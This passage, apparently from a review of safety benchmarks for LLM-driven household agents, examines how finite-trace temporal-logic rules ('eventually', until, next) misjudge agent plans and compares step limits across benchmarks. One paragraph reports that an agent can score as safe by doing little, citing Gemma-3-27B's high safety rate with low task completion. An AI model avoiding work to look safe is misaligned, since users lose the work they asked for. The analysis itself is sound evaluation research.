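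To check the simulated actions, Zhan and colleagues merge several runs from the same starting state into a tree and require each rule to hold on every branch. At the end of a branch, "next" is false, and "always" is true if the condition still holds there. Both match finite-trace semantics. In their written explanation, "eventually" requires only that the condition become true at some point, and they don't discuss branches that end before it does. A search of a finite tree would naturally treat such a branch as a violation, so one branch that ends with the stove still on would fail the whole tree.

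This verdict is reasonable for a plan that the agent presents as complete. Agents that receive only text write all their actions in advance, so the trace can end because the plan has ended. The verdict would be less reasonable if the evaluator stopped the run while the agent was walking towards the stove.

In one of the paper's example tasks, cooking some food, the goal conflicts with an "eventually" requirement at the end of the trace. The goal state has the oven on with a saucepan on top, but a safety rule requires the oven to be turned off eventually. A plan that stops at the goal leaves the rule unmet, and a plan that then turns the oven off no longer ends in the goal state. On an infinite trace there would be no conflict, because the agent could reach the goal and turn the oven off later. For the best model, 88.8% of the valid plans counted as both successful and safe, so either few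 tasks have this conflict or the check for success or safety is more lenient than the prompt suggests.

Another rule is meant to keep an unplugged appliance off until someone plugs it in again. It is written as G(unplugged → (off U plugged in)). But the until operator, U, also requires that someone eventually plug the appliance in, so an agent that unplugs a toaster and leaves it unplugged violates the formula, even though that is probably the safest thing it could have done. The English rule needs the weaker operator W, which doesn't have this requirement.

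A rule about the stove has a similar problem with "next". It requires a saucepan to be on the stove in the step after the stove is on. If the trace ends with the stove on, the rule fails even if the saucepan is already in place. Replacing "next" with weak next (N) would fix this.

At an earlier stage, however, Zhan and colleagues grade an agent's translation of a rule by using Büchi automata to check whether the agent's formula is equivalent to the correct one on infinite traces. Two formulas can pass this test and still give different verdicts on a finite trace. For example, one rule in the paper requires a cut in the step after the agent picks up a knife, G(held → X cut). A version with N instead of X is equivalent on infinite traces, but if a trace ends just as the agent picks up the knife, the original fails and the N version passes. Comparing the formulas on finite traces would detect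 the difference.

The results also show that an agent can look safe by doing little. Gemma-3-27B had the highest safety rate of the nine agents in the main comparison, 77.3%, but completed only 30.5% of its tasks. On the long tasks, 87.6% of its runs were safe, 4.8% succeeded, and only 1.8% did both. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents with camera images are safer because they can see hazards. That may be part of the explanation, but an agent can also avoid violations by never taking actions that create later requirements, such as turning on a stove that it must then turn off. Doing little doesn't improve an agent's score on their combined measure, which counts only runs that are both successful and safe.

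### Limits and end-of-trace rules compared

These four works can show which scoring rules exist and how they go wrong, but not how common each rule is. Bouke's larger audit is better evidence of how common they are. All four works rely mainly on simulated or artificial tasks, and none observes a service that keeps running after the agent has finished, so they provide little evidence of how evaluators of live systems would score settle.

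| Benchmark | Limit | Basis for the limit | A run that hits it | Separate count of such runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | policies: 1.2 × the 90th percentile of demonstration time; agents: four times that, and 150 decisions | demonstrations | failure | not on the leaderboards |
| Li and colleagues | 600 or 1,000 action calls; agents also 120 model calls and 3,300 seconds | none given with the settings | failure | for 90 agent runs |
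| Elkoussy and Perez | 10d + 10 tool calls | none given, but tasks above 50 calls removed | missing calls count as violations | not in the main results |

| Trace checker | Rule at the end of a trace | Respond | Settle | Infinite-trace rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkoussy and Perez | treats the trace as complete | as an example, not in the benchmark | no | no |
| Zhan and colleagues | "next" fails; "always" passes if the condition still holds | yes | no | only for comparing formulas |
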